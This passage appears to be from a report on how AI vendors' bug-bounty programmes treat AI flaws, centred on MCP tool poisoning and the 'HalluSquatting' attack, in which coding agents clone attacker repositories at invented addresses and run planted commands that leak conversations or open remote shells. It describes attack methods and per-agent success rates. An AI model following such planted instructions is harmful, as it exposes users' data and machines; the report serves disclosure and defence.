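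*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A fault in one of these models could affect several competing products at once, including those whose vendors don't make their own models.

Researchers who find an AI flaw often don't know where to report it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers asked the team several times where to report a flaw that affected more than one AI developer, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, since people use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website or inside products such as Cursor, but most forms ask only for the model's name.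 The team also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, and has built a form that can send one report to several companies and coordinating bodies.

Sending a report to several organisations does not guarantee that any of them will accept it. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, studied a type of prompt injection that hides instructions in the description of an add-on tool. Such tools often connect to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The researchers filed five reports with four organisations that supply building blocks for agents, and all five were unsuccessful:

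- The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the protection lies in the host application's review of tool calls.
- LangChain, which received two reports, said its library should pass tool information along unchanged and was not the place to validate it.
- Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control a tool server, and that its documentation describes those servers as trusted.
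- deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expected users to vet outside servers themselves, though it promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

Five reports from one team cannot show how often vendors refuse, and some of these replies are defensible. The attack assumes that the user has connected a malicious server, so Microsoft and deepset can argue, as Tom's agent vendor could, that the user vouched for it. However, all five reports concerned frameworks or MCP's software kit, and in the researchers' tests the attack's success depended far more on the model than on the framework. The attack succeeded in 0.4% of tests with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve setups they compared had overall success rates between 23% and 26%.

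## What do the largest programmes accept and refuse today?

Most of the companies behind the main coding agents have published new or revised rules for reports of AI flaws since Piao and colleagues stopped collecting policies in August 2025. Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. The current version of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* dates from 7 April 2026, and Anthropic last changed its rules on 7 May. GitHub (2026) set new rewards for reports made from 27 July. Cursor explained its position in a July 2026 forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*.

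| Company | Prompt injection from third-party content | Hallucination | Flaws in third-party products | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts it if it makes a user's agent do harm or leak data at least 50% of the time | Does not mention it | Accepts harmful flaws in connectors and MCP integrations | Up to $7,500 for safety, up to $100,000 for security |
| Anthropic | Does not mention it | Excludes it | Excludes dependency hijacking, and may pay $100 if a third party makes the fix | $100 for reports that only change documentation; no other sum in the policy text |
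| Google | Pays for harmful actions and data theft, not for bad content | Excludes it | Does not authorise tests of its cloud customers' applications | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Accepts it if it harms someone other than the attacker | Excludes cases where a model only appears to run code | Accepts them if they affect the service, but sends flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI | $250 to $30,000 |
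| GitHub | Accepts it only with a concrete security impact | Holds users responsible for unexpected output from untrusted input they supplied | Sends flaws in Copilot Chat for VS Code to Microsoft | $250 to $10,000, or $1,000 to over $30,000 for invited researchers |
| Cursor | Generally excludes it if the hostile content was already in the user's workspace | Unclear | Generally excludes harm from malicious tools the customer added | Unclear |

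xAI's position on all four points is unclear. The best guide to it is how the company handled the HalluSquatting report.

### Harmful actions and bad content

Google's rules seem contradictory at first. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* relayed Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, including a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

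Google judges a prompt injection by its result. If planted text only makes a model produce something false or offensive, Google treats that as a content issue and asks people to report it through the product. If the text makes the product change a victim's account or leak private data, the report can earn a reward. Google's October 2023 criteria were similar. They accepted injections that a victim could not see and that altered the victim's account, and excluded false content that users generated in their own sessions.

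Google's 2025 programme set separate rewards for AI flaws. A flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard tier that includes Jules, Google's coding agent. A flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier. A good report can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

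For invented package names, this line separates a model that recommends a package from an agent that installs it. If a chatbot suggests a package that does not exist and the user installs an attacker's version by hand, the model has only produced wrong text, so Google would probably call it a content issue. If an agent installs the package itself and the package copies the user's files, that is an outcome Google pays for. The large studies of invented package names measured wrong recommendations, so their error rates alone would not make a valid report.

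Microsoft also judges by the result, and it rates severity. In August 2023 it extended its existing severity ratings to AI systems, partly to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework (Microsoft, 2023). In the current table, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, deciding only whether it is in scope.

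The firm whose agent reads bug reports overnight would clearly be a Critical case on this scale, since the attack needs nothing from the staff. Maria's case is harder to place because she asked for a charting tool, though she would have done so even without an attacker. Microsoft gives "one or more clicks" as its example of interaction, which does not settle whether a request like hers counts.

How a flaw is classified can affect the reward as much as its severity. In Microsoft's Copilot reward table, a Critical flaw earns at most $8,000 as "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection, and at most $30,000 as code injection. Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher who shows that planted text led to code running has good reason to report it as code injection, although Microsoft decides the classification. The table covers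 the general Copilot assistant in browsers, Windows and phone apps, while the coding product, GitHub Copilot, has different rules.

Cursor is the main exception to judging by results. It generally puts issues out of scope if they depend on malicious material "already being present" in the agent's context, reasoning that customers decide which repositories, prompts, outside content and tools to bring in. That reasoning fits Tom, who opened a stranger's project, but it fits Maria badly because her workspace contained nothing hostile until the agent downloaded the wrong copy. A triager could accept her case under Cursor's wording, but could also reply that she had asked for outside content.

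### When is a wrong address a hallucination?

Anthropic has the broadest exclusion. It groups hallucinations with jailbreaks and harmful content as issues of "model content and responses", which are outside the scope of its programme for flaws in infrastructure and code, and asks people to report them to a separate email address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that make a model break its rules whatever the question, so an address invented by a model is a poor fit for both programmes.

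A researcher with a case like Maria's would have a better chance with Anthropic if they showed a failure in Claude Code's own software. Anthropic accepts reports of commands that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, though it warns that it will treat many as duplicates while it works on a general fix. But if users let Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs an altered file, Anthropic holds the users responsible.

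Anthropic's exclusion of dependency hijacking is also ambiguous. The term usually means taking over a package that existing software relies on. Squatting on a package name that a model invented is similar, but no software relied on the package before the model invented it, so a triager could reasonably read the exclusion either way.

Microsoft's exclusion is much narrower and covers a model that answers as though it had run someone's code when nothing ran. Microsoft applies the same exclusion to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The exclusion would not cover an agent that actually downloads a hostile repository, even if the model hallucinated the address.

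Google's exclusion of hallucinations is harder to interpret. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed them among the content issues that the 2025 programme does not cover. The 2023 criteria placed them under content that users generate in their own sessions. In a squatting attack, the agent also makes its mistake in the user's own session, but an outsider benefits.

In its list of shared responsibilities, GitHub makes users responsible for "unexpected output" from a language model processing untrusted input, because they chose to supply that input, though it does not use the word "hallucination". Maria supplied only the name of a genuine tool, so GitHub's reason does not apply to her. OpenAI's announcement does not mention hallucinations, so a researcher reporting one to OpenAI would rely on its rules for injections and harmful actions.

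### Flaws in somebody else's product

Microsoft made the largest change on third-party flaws. Tom Gallagher, who runs its security response centre, announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (December 2025) that critical flaws with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services would qualify for a reward, whoever owned the code. Microsoft also promised to do whatever it takes to fix such flaws, including in open-source code. Its earlier programmes had each covered a defined list of products.

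Under its expanded bug-bounty policy, Microsoft received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That is about 4% of the more than $20 million it awarded over the year.

The promise covers only critical flaws that affect an online service, whereas many coding agents run on the developer's own machine. It also concerns code that Microsoft's services depend on, and does not obviously cover a hostile repository or tool server that a customer connects. Microsoft objected to Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning report on that ground.

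OpenAI accepts reports of flaws in the links between its products and other services. According to DIGIT, these include MCP integrations that an attacker can trick or bypass to cause real harm, such as acting under someone else's account. Researchers must obey the terms of service of any third party involved in an MCP test. This rule protects outside companies from unwanted attacks but also gives them some control over what researchers can test.

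Anthropic may pay $100 when it passes a flaw to a third party that then fixes it. It also tells researchers they are free to report similar flaws to other companies. Google's general programme does not authorise tests of applications that its cloud customers run.

These rules can send one report to several companies. For example, the HalluSquatting attack targeted GitHub Copilot Chat running on an OpenAI model. GitHub refers flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for the Visual Studio Code (VS Code) editor to Microsoft, which owns and maintains the extension. Microsoft's rules for its general Copilot refer flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If Microsoft treated the coding extension the same way, it could pass on the part of the report about the invented address. OpenAI's safety programme, however, covers OpenAI's own products, and Copilot Chat is not one of them. Each referral is reasonable,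 but the researcher might find no company that accepts the whole attack.

### What a report has to prove

These rules often require the researcher to show that the attack crossed a security boundary, had an effect someone else can verify, and can be reproduced.

Each company decides what counts as a vulnerability in its own products, often more narrowly than researchers expect. For one of its Copilot agents, GitHub asks for evidence that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that its changes took effect without the required review. An agent that writes bad code inside that repository because of a planted comment meets neither condition. GitHub says it already knows that hidden text in issues and files may influence the agent, so showing that it does is not enough.

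Researchers at Manifold found that a repository could run a command before Cursor asked the user whether to trust it. Cursor released a version that moved the command behind the trust prompt. Six days later, in July 2026, it closed their report as informative, partly because they had not shown a bypass of workspace trust, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

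The verifiable effect must be something beyond the model's own words. Microsoft excludes reports in which a model only appears to run code, such as when a chatbot says it has deleted a database but has no access to one. Google requires reporters to verify their findings and show a clear threat. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it describes what an attack "could lead to" without showing that it does.

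In May 2026, GitHub announced a stricter standard of proof for bug-bounty reports. Every report must include a working demonstration with a concrete security impact, and researchers must check the findings of any automated tool before submitting them. GitHub now closes reports about problems on its published list of exclusions as "Not Applicable", which can damage the reporter's standing on HackerOne. Reporters get branded merchandise instead of money if their report leads GitHub to fix its code or documentation but doesn't show a significant security impact.

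The July changes then cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to over $30,000 and now earns $10,000. Researchers can get the higher rates by joining an invitation-only group, which requires one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers get up to four submissions to establish a record.

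GitHub blames the volume of unproven reports, many of them written with AI. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, described a similar problem in CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*, saying that AI tools fill reports with speculative claims that a person must then check one by one. The problem may be easing in places, though. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl and had closed its bounty programme over bad reports, said that low-quality submissions had fallen considerably since March as models improved.

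Stricter proof requirements affect reports about agents more than most other reports, because planted text may work on one run and fail on the next. The reporter needs many runs to show how often the attack works, and a newcomer who submits an unreliable demonstration can use up one of four chances.

Most programmes require reproducibility without saying how often an attack must succeed, although OpenAI does specify a rate. Anthropic refuses rewards for reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the issue. Microsoft wants the flaw to be reproducible on the latest version and asks for the conversation ID.

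### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports about abuse and safety even when they do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. In 2024, by contrast, the rules of OpenAI's security programme offered rewards for model problems only in a few cases of academic research.

OpenAI's new programme covers attacks on products including Codex in which an outsider's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Rewards reach $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a recommended fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI can also move a report to its security programme, where the maximum reward is $100,000. Reporting a planted instruction that exposes a hole in Codex's sandbox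 might therefore earn far more than reporting one that only gets the model to follow it.

Spira and colleagues did not test any of OpenAI's agents, so the rule would not have applied to their results. Their figures still show what a 50% threshold would accept and refuse. For each test, the table compares that threshold with the success rate of the whole attack and the success rate once the agent had fetched the attacker's copy.

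| Agent and model | Whole attack | Reaches 50%? | After the fetch | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 20% | No | 40% | No |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | No | 71% | Yes |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 30% | No | 35% | No |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 35% | No | 100% | Yes |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 40% | No | 40% | No |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 45% | No | 82% | Yes |
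| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 65% | Yes | 65% | Yes |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | Yes | 100% | Yes |

The attack on Gemini CLI succeeded in 20% of runs, which is clearly below the threshold. But if 1,000 people asked the agent for the same project while the attacker held the invented address, and the agent behaved as it did in the laboratory, the attacker would run code on about 200 of their machines. An attack that worked every time but reached only ten people would pass the threshold and do a twentieth of the damage.

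Which attacks meet OpenAI's 50% threshold depends on how OpenAI counts success. If the whole attack must succeed half the time, the attack meets the threshold on only one of the six coding agents in the table (Windsurf). If the count starts when the agent has the hostile text, it does so on four. The announcement refers to attacker text that can "reliably hijack" an agent, which favours the second method, but it does not mention attacks that also depend on the model inventing an address.

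OpenAI's announcement does not state how many attempts the company will make either. Near the threshold, chance can decide the result. An attack that works 45% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least five times in a triager's ten attempts. Even Windsurf's 65%, from 20 runs, is compatible with a true rate somewhat below half.

A threshold makes a triager's work easier and helps in checking a fix. If an attack worked half the time and the fix did nothing, five attempts in a row would still fail about 3% of the time. For an attack that worked 20% of the time, the vendor would need 14 failures in a row to get that chance below 5%, and for a 2% attack it would need 149. That is a lot of requests to type by hand, but a company that makes an agent can automate the runs. The effort of testing therefore explains a minimum rate at the first review better than it explains refusing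 every report below that rate.

The 50% rule suits attacks on a specific victim. An attacker who emails one executive a planted instruction may get only one attempt before someone notices, so a method that usually fails is a smaller threat. A low success rate matters much less for HalluSquatting because it doesn't target anyone in particular and, as with spam, reaching each additional victim takes almost no extra effort.

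The rule will also exclude more findings as models improve. An injection that works one time in ten against a well-defended agent could be an important discovery, especially if the vendor believed the agent resisted nearly everything. OpenAI can reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Prompt injection is a listed category, so this discretion doesn't cover it.

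### Telling a leak from a hallucination

A problem that cannot be reproduced may still be real. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's bounty programme on Bugcrowd. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like another person's medical information. Nothing in Uzonyi's conversation or files explained it.

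ChatGPT might have shown one customer's data to another, a serious breach, or it might have invented a patient, since language models can write convincing medical records about people who do not exist. Nobody could tell which had happened by reading the output.

The first reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi sent a follow-up insisting that the data was real, but it was marked as a duplicate. He then sent a third report with "URGENT" in its title. OpenAI and Bugcrowd reopened the case after a broader internal review found a technical problem that, in the reviewer's words, "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it, rated the report P1, the highest priority, and paid $2,000.

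Uzonyi gives the only detailed account. Uzonyi writes in the summary that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but later writes that OpenAI did not confirm that the information was authentic or personal. An underlying fault did exist, and OpenAI considered the report critical. A leak is a likely explanation, but the public record does not prove it.

The case still shows a weakness in the reproducibility test. Uzonyi's evidence did not change between the rejection and the reward. OpenAI reversed its decision after looking more closely at its own systems, which no outside researcher could do. A fault that depends on the timing of other people's requests may never recur for the person who saw it, however carefully they repeat the prompt.

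Other rules can make a flaw even harder to prove. Anthropic, for example, tells researchers to avoid other users' data and to do only what is needed to demonstrate a flaw. These rules sensibly protect customers, but a researcher who has seen one apparent leak can hardly collect ten more to measure how often it happens without repeatedly exposing strangers' records.

Uzonyi proposes that someone with access to the vendor's logs should check any report of another person's data before anyone closes it as not reproducible. These checks could take too much staff time, since programmes already struggle with AI-written reports, and any chatbot can invent personal details to put in one. Uzonyi would give priority to reports with specific and consistent details, on the view that models rarely fabricate those coherently. That is a weak filter, because language models are good at producing consistent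 detail. It might be better to have software search the vendor's stored files for the exact text in the report. This would take little staff time, though it would only work for data that the vendor had kept.

A report about an invented address gives the triager much more evidence. The model made up the address, but the download and any command that followed were real, and both usually leave records on the user's machine. A triager can check those records and see who owns the address without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake.

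## How did ten vendors answer the same report?

Before publishing HalluSquatting in July 2026, Spira and colleagues reported it to model makers, agent vendors and code platforms. Their paper includes replies that ten vendors sent between 4 February and 23 May. Seven vendors rejected the report, while Google, Cline and ClawHub left open whether they would change anything, and none of the ten offered to pay.

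| Date (2026) | Vendor | Part in the tests | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | GitHub | Code platform | Refused | The risk comes from models and agents, and nobody bypassed a GitHub control |
| 4 March | Cline | Agent | Will consider warnings or guardrails | Any use of a language model carries this risk |
| 23 March | Cursor | Agent | Refused a bounty | The user asked for an untrusted repository |
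| 22 April | Google | Model and agent | Passed it to a product team | None yet |
| 6 May | OpenAI | Model | Refused | The content of prompts and responses is out of scope |
| 6 May | OpenClaw | Agent | Closed as out of scope | A trusted operator installed the skill |
| 7 May | Anthropic | Model | Closed as informative | Hallucinations, other companies' agents and dependency hijacking are all out of scope |
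| 7 May | xAI | Model | Refused and sent to a safety mailbox | Model issues are out of scope |
| 16 May | ClawHub | Skill marketplace | Evaluating several changes | The assistant picks the wrong name, and the marketplace has its own checks |
| 23 May | NanoClaw | Agent | Not a vulnerability | The damage stays inside the container |

The paper doesn't include the reports, so the ten vendors may not have read the same text. GitHub, Cline and Cursor had answered before the researchers ran their main Cursor CLI tests, which used a version dated 8 April.

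ZeroClaw had not answered a report sent on 15 May, and the researchers still planned to inform Windsurf and Copilot. Windsurf's answer would have been especially useful because the full attack succeeded more often on its agent than on any other coding agent. The researchers may have contacted both by July, when SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* reported that they had notified the affected vendors. Neither Windsurf nor Copilot appears to have answered publicly.

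### Pointing to another product

GitHub wrote that the risk arose from hallucinations and from agents that trust what they download. It expects people to create repositories under any available name, and the researchers had not bypassed a platform control or needed access to a victim's repository.

GitHub is right that none of its own controls failed, because the researchers only registered unused account names, which anyone may do. But GitHub also said that the report "does not present a security risk", and then went on to describe the risk. A platform can be able to prevent harm even when it has no vulnerability. For example, Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms reserve the wrong names that models are likely to invent. GitHub did not discuss any such change.

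GitHub also responded only as a platform, although it supplies Copilot, one of the agents that followed the planted instructions. Some of the agent behaviour it pointed to was therefore its own product's. The February report may not have mentioned Copilot's behaviour, because the researchers had not yet reported those results.

Anthropic gave three reasons on 7 May, any one of which would have been enough to close the report. Its policy excludes hallucinations, the tests used other companies' agents, and it classed registering invented names as dependency hijacking, which the policy also excludes.

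The point about other companies' agents is largely fair, because the researchers did not test Claude Code. However, NanoClaw's developers built it directly on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, so in the NanoClaw tests Anthropic had supplied part of the harness as well as the model. Anthropic's reply did not address this.

Anthropic's use of the dependency-hijacking exclusion is harder to defend. Anthropic can do little when an attacker takes over a package that other people's software already uses. But an invented package name becomes useful to an attacker only because models produce it, and Anthropic could train its models to produce such names less often.

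ClawHub sees a weakness in the assistant when it turns a request into the wrong skill identifier, but accepts that the flaw is its own when a hostile skill gets past the marketplace's reviews and scans. It added that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because those checks can block the download.

This is a sensible division, but ClawHub's own installation guidance seems to contribute to the first problem. When the researchers asked six chat models for the install command without that guidance, none produced the wrong identifier that OpenClaw kept choosing. (The models invented other download sources instead.)

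The tests could not show whether ClawHub's checks would have stopped the attack, but there is some reason to doubt it. In June, the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several stores' scanners in under an hour, according to The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026).

### Excluding the category

OpenAI replied through Bugcrowd that it does not reward issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they have a "directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". This is a reasonable condition. The attack had a verifiable impact, because hostile code ran, but it ran in agents such as GitHub Copilot Chat and OpenClaw, which are not OpenAI's services. The same demonstration against Codex would have been a much better fit for the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI had opened six weeks earlier.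 The researchers also told security engineers at OpenAI directly, but do not report the outcome.

xAI praised the research and then refused it, calling hallucination and prompt injection "model-level issues rather than infrastructure or application vulnerabilities". The study contains good evidence against drawing the line there. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two versions of Cursor CLI and asked for librepods in three different ways. With the January version, the agent gave a wrong address in 65 to 75% of runs. With the April version, the request "clone librepods" led to a web search in 95% of runs and a wrong address in about 6%.

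The model had the same name in both tests, so the improvement probably came from Cursor's software, unless Google changed the model between tests. The improvement was incomplete, because requests to print the cloning command still produced a wrong address 90% of the time. Cursor rejected the researchers' report between those two versions. A vendor can turn down a bounty claim and still improve its product, but there is no evidence that the report led to this change.

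Anthropic and xAI both redirected the researchers to mailboxes for problems with their models. This makes sense in principle, because the people who train a model can reduce its errors, unlike those who triage infrastructure flaws, but it achieved little in practice. The researchers had received no reply from Anthropic's mailbox when they finished their paper. That mailbox may have been a poor destination anyway, since Anthropic's model-safety programme pays for universal jailbreaks.

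xAI's safety team answered on 19 May with what looks like a standard acknowledgement. It said that it was processing reports about the exploitation of models and would get in touch if it needed more information. It also asked people to send security vulnerabilities to xAI's bug-bounty programme, which had refused this report twelve days earlier.

### Holding the user responsible

Cursor's programme excludes prompt injections that involve "asking the AI to run untrusted instructions". Cursor told the researchers that this exclusion covers asking the agent to clone an untrusted repository.

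But the user in these tests asked for librepods, a genuine project with more than 24,000 stars, not for an untrusted repository. As in Maria's case, the agent filled in the wrong owner.

Letting an agent download and run the real librepods is a risk, as Cursor could still argue, because it is a stranger's code too. A user can judge that risk from the project's reputation, but that reputation does not help them judge a copy they don't know they have.

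Cursor would have had a better argument if it had pointed to the permission prompt. According to The Hacker News, these agents ask before running commands by default, and the exposure comes from modes that turn the prompt off. A user who approves a command has had a chance to stop it. However, the command in the researchers' test looked like an ordinary setup check, so many users would probably have approved it.

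OpenClaw closed the report under its published security policy. Under that policy, a trusted operator who installs a skill also extends trust to whatever the skill does afterward, and prompt injection merits a CVE only if the attacker also gets past a separate control, such as an approval step or a sandbox.

OpenClaw applied this policy consistently, and the researchers had not bypassed any such control. But the policy assumes the operator knows which skill they are installing. In the tests, the operator asked for the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub and OpenClaw mistakenly chose a different identifier, so the operator's trust in the requested skill did not extend to the one OpenClaw picked.

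OpenClaw also objected that the report did not identify any OpenClaw code that crosses a security boundary. That is a fair criticism of the bug report, because engineers need to know what to change. But turning a user's words into an identifier is a step in OpenClaw's product, even though a model performs it.

A month earlier, OpenClaw had issued an advisory about a different weakness in its installs from ClawHub. According to GitLab's *ClawHub package downloads are not enforced with integrity verification* (2026), OpenClaw could install plugins without enforcing integrity checks on the downloaded files. Either flaw could leave operators with software they did not ask for, but the missing check was an ordinary coding error. Fixing it does not help against squatting, because the attacker's files match the attacker's own listing.

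### Counting on the container

NanoClaw runs each agent in a *container*, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Its maintainers replied that they already assume anyone with access to an agent can take all the data it holds. They considered the result expected behaviour because the researchers' code never escaped to the host machine.

NanoClaw's container does protect the owner, because an attacker confined to it cannot read the rest of the disk. By contrast, a typical OpenClaw installation gives the agent access to the command line, files and network by default, according to Spira and colleagues.

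But people give a personal assistant their messages and accounts so that it can be useful, and the container does not protect data the agent already holds. In all ten runs with NanoClaw, the hostile skill sent the user's conversations to the researchers' server. In all ten runs of another test, it gave them remote control of the command line inside the container. An attacker could use that control to add the container to a botnet, the outcome the researchers warn about.

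NanoClaw's reply also leaves out how the attacker got in. Its threat model describes what someone with access to an agent can do, but this attacker gained access because the assistant installed the wrong skill.

### Treating it as a possible improvement

Cline replied that hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models, and that it would consider adding warnings or guardrails. It did not commit to a change or give a date. One obvious setting to change was its default of running Python commands without asking, which removed the user's last chance to stop the attack.

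Google filed a bug with the team responsible for the product and promised to tell the researchers what the team decided. Google was the only one of the ten vendors that supplied both the model and the agent in the same test, so it had no other company to blame. That may help explain why it did not dismiss the report, although one case is weak evidence.

ClawHub made the most specific offer. It agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, meaning they can bring in hostile software through the channels people use to install things. It was considering reserving risky names, checking new names more strictly when they are close to existing ones, and requiring assistants to look up a skill before installing it.

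The lookup would help only if ClawHub also improved its search so that it finds the right skill. The researchers searched for three skills documented in Chinese, using their English titles. Each time, ClawHub's search ranked the researchers' own copy first and left the genuine skill out of the top ten.

### Where the refusals meet

When the attack succeeded in the test of Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model invented the repository's owner, and Cursor's agent downloaded the researchers' copy from GitHub and ran the hostile code. GitHub blamed the model and the agent for such attacks. Anthropic said the agent belonged to another company, and Cursor said the user had asked for an untrusted repository. Together, these answers leave responsibility with the user, who asked for the right project and was the only party with no say in which account it came from.

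The skill attack produced a similar result. ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, held the assistant responsible, OpenClaw held the operator responsible, and Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had chosen the wrong identifier, excluded the category. OpenClaw told the researchers that the matter was out of scope, and ten days later ClawHub told them that the risk was real and that assistants needed hardening.

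Each vendor may be right about its own rules, but their explanations of the cause conflict. xAI said the problem was not an application vulnerability, while ClawHub attributed it to the client application. The experiments suggest that both the model and the application matter.

None of the ten vendors offered to pass the report to another vendor or to work with one on a fix. Anthropic and xAI redirected the researchers only within their own companies. Each refusal might have done little harm if another vendor had taken on the rest of the problem, but no vendor had reason to think another would.

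### What has changed since

As of early December 2026, none of the ten vendors appears to have announced a fix for HalluSquatting or commented on it publicly. Some relevant products have changed, but nothing links those changes to the report.

The clearest change is in how people install skills. On 24 May, OpenClaw's documentation gave an install command that needed only the skill's identifier. By 9 July, its *Skills* page showed a command that also includes the owner's name, and a way to verify skills from ClawHub. This lets a careful user see whose skill they are getting. But the model could also invent the owner's name, as happens with GitHub addresses, unless the assistant looks it up.

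ClawHub has also become stricter about names. OffSeq's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* describes plugins whose publishers had used prefixes that made them look like official OpenClaw or ClawHub products. ClawHub then reserved those prefixes in its registry. OpenClaw's documentation from June explains how a project can ask ClawHub's staff to reserve or transfer a name that seems to impersonate it. This procedure is less useful against squatting on names that models invent, because the project's owner would first have to find out what those names are.

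On 29 October, an attacker later put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's own marketplace. The incident affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor removed the extension and rebuilt the marketplace. In *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Cursor acknowledged that the incident involved "credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

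Users had also chosen to install that extension, yet Cursor did not disclaim the problem on those grounds. The difference from March is that the attacker had used Cursor's own credentials and marketplace. In the HalluSquatting tests, the hostile copy was on GitHub, and Cursor operated only the agent that fetched it.

Cursor may also find it harder to separate itself from a model's mistakes. SpaceX now owns the company, and Cursor's website lists xAI's Grok among its models. One of the researchers' successful attacks was on Cursor CLI running Grok. In the spring, Cursor and xAI rejected the report separately. Cursor held the user responsible, and xAI cited its exclusion of model issues.

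Vendors do sometimes fix references to names that nobody owns, as an earlier case shows. In November 2025, the security company Koi reported that coding editors from Google, Cursor and Windsurf were recommending extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, the registry the editors used. Anyone could have registered the names. Koi registered some of them with harmless placeholders, which more than 1,000 developers installed, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*.

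Google closed Koi's report within two days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". But Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reported that all three companies later released fixes. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, removed unofficial contributors and added safeguards, although Koi had only registered unclaimed names there, much as Spira and colleagues did on GitHub.

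The editors' wrong names came from a configuration file that the vendors shipped and could correct. A model generates wrong names while it works, so an agent vendor has no such file to correct and would need to have the agent check each name before fetching anything.

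## Who is responsible when a user opens an untrusted repository?

Cursor's objection to the HalluSquatting report was that the user had asked for an untrusted repository. That objection does fit cases like Tom's, where someone knowingly opens a stranger's project. Developers routinely do this to review a contribution, reproduce a bug or try a library, and attackers exploit it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and the developers' editor then ran a task defined in the project.

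### What the trust prompt asks

A software project can include settings that tell an editor which programs to start and when. An editor that loads a stranger's project normally may therefore run the stranger's programs before the user has read any of the files.

VS Code introduced *workspace trust* in 2021 to prevent this. It asked users whether they trusted the people who wrote a folder's files. If they said no, the editor opened the folder in Restricted Mode, where they could look around without executing any code and decide later (Microsoft, 2021). Cursor is based on a copy of VS Code, and several command-line agents have adopted similar prompts.

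According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, VS Code now opens each unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode until the user grants trust. Restricted Mode disables or limits the terminal, tasks, debugging, project settings and extensions. It also switches off AI agents, because any file an agent reads could contain a prompt injection.

Once the user grants trust, the project can run code with the user's own access, but that trust "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe", according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. If the project then does harm, the vendor can reply that the user allowed it. That reply is fair only if the user actually had to decide whether to trust the project before anything ran.

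### Eight months to fix a flaw in Cursor

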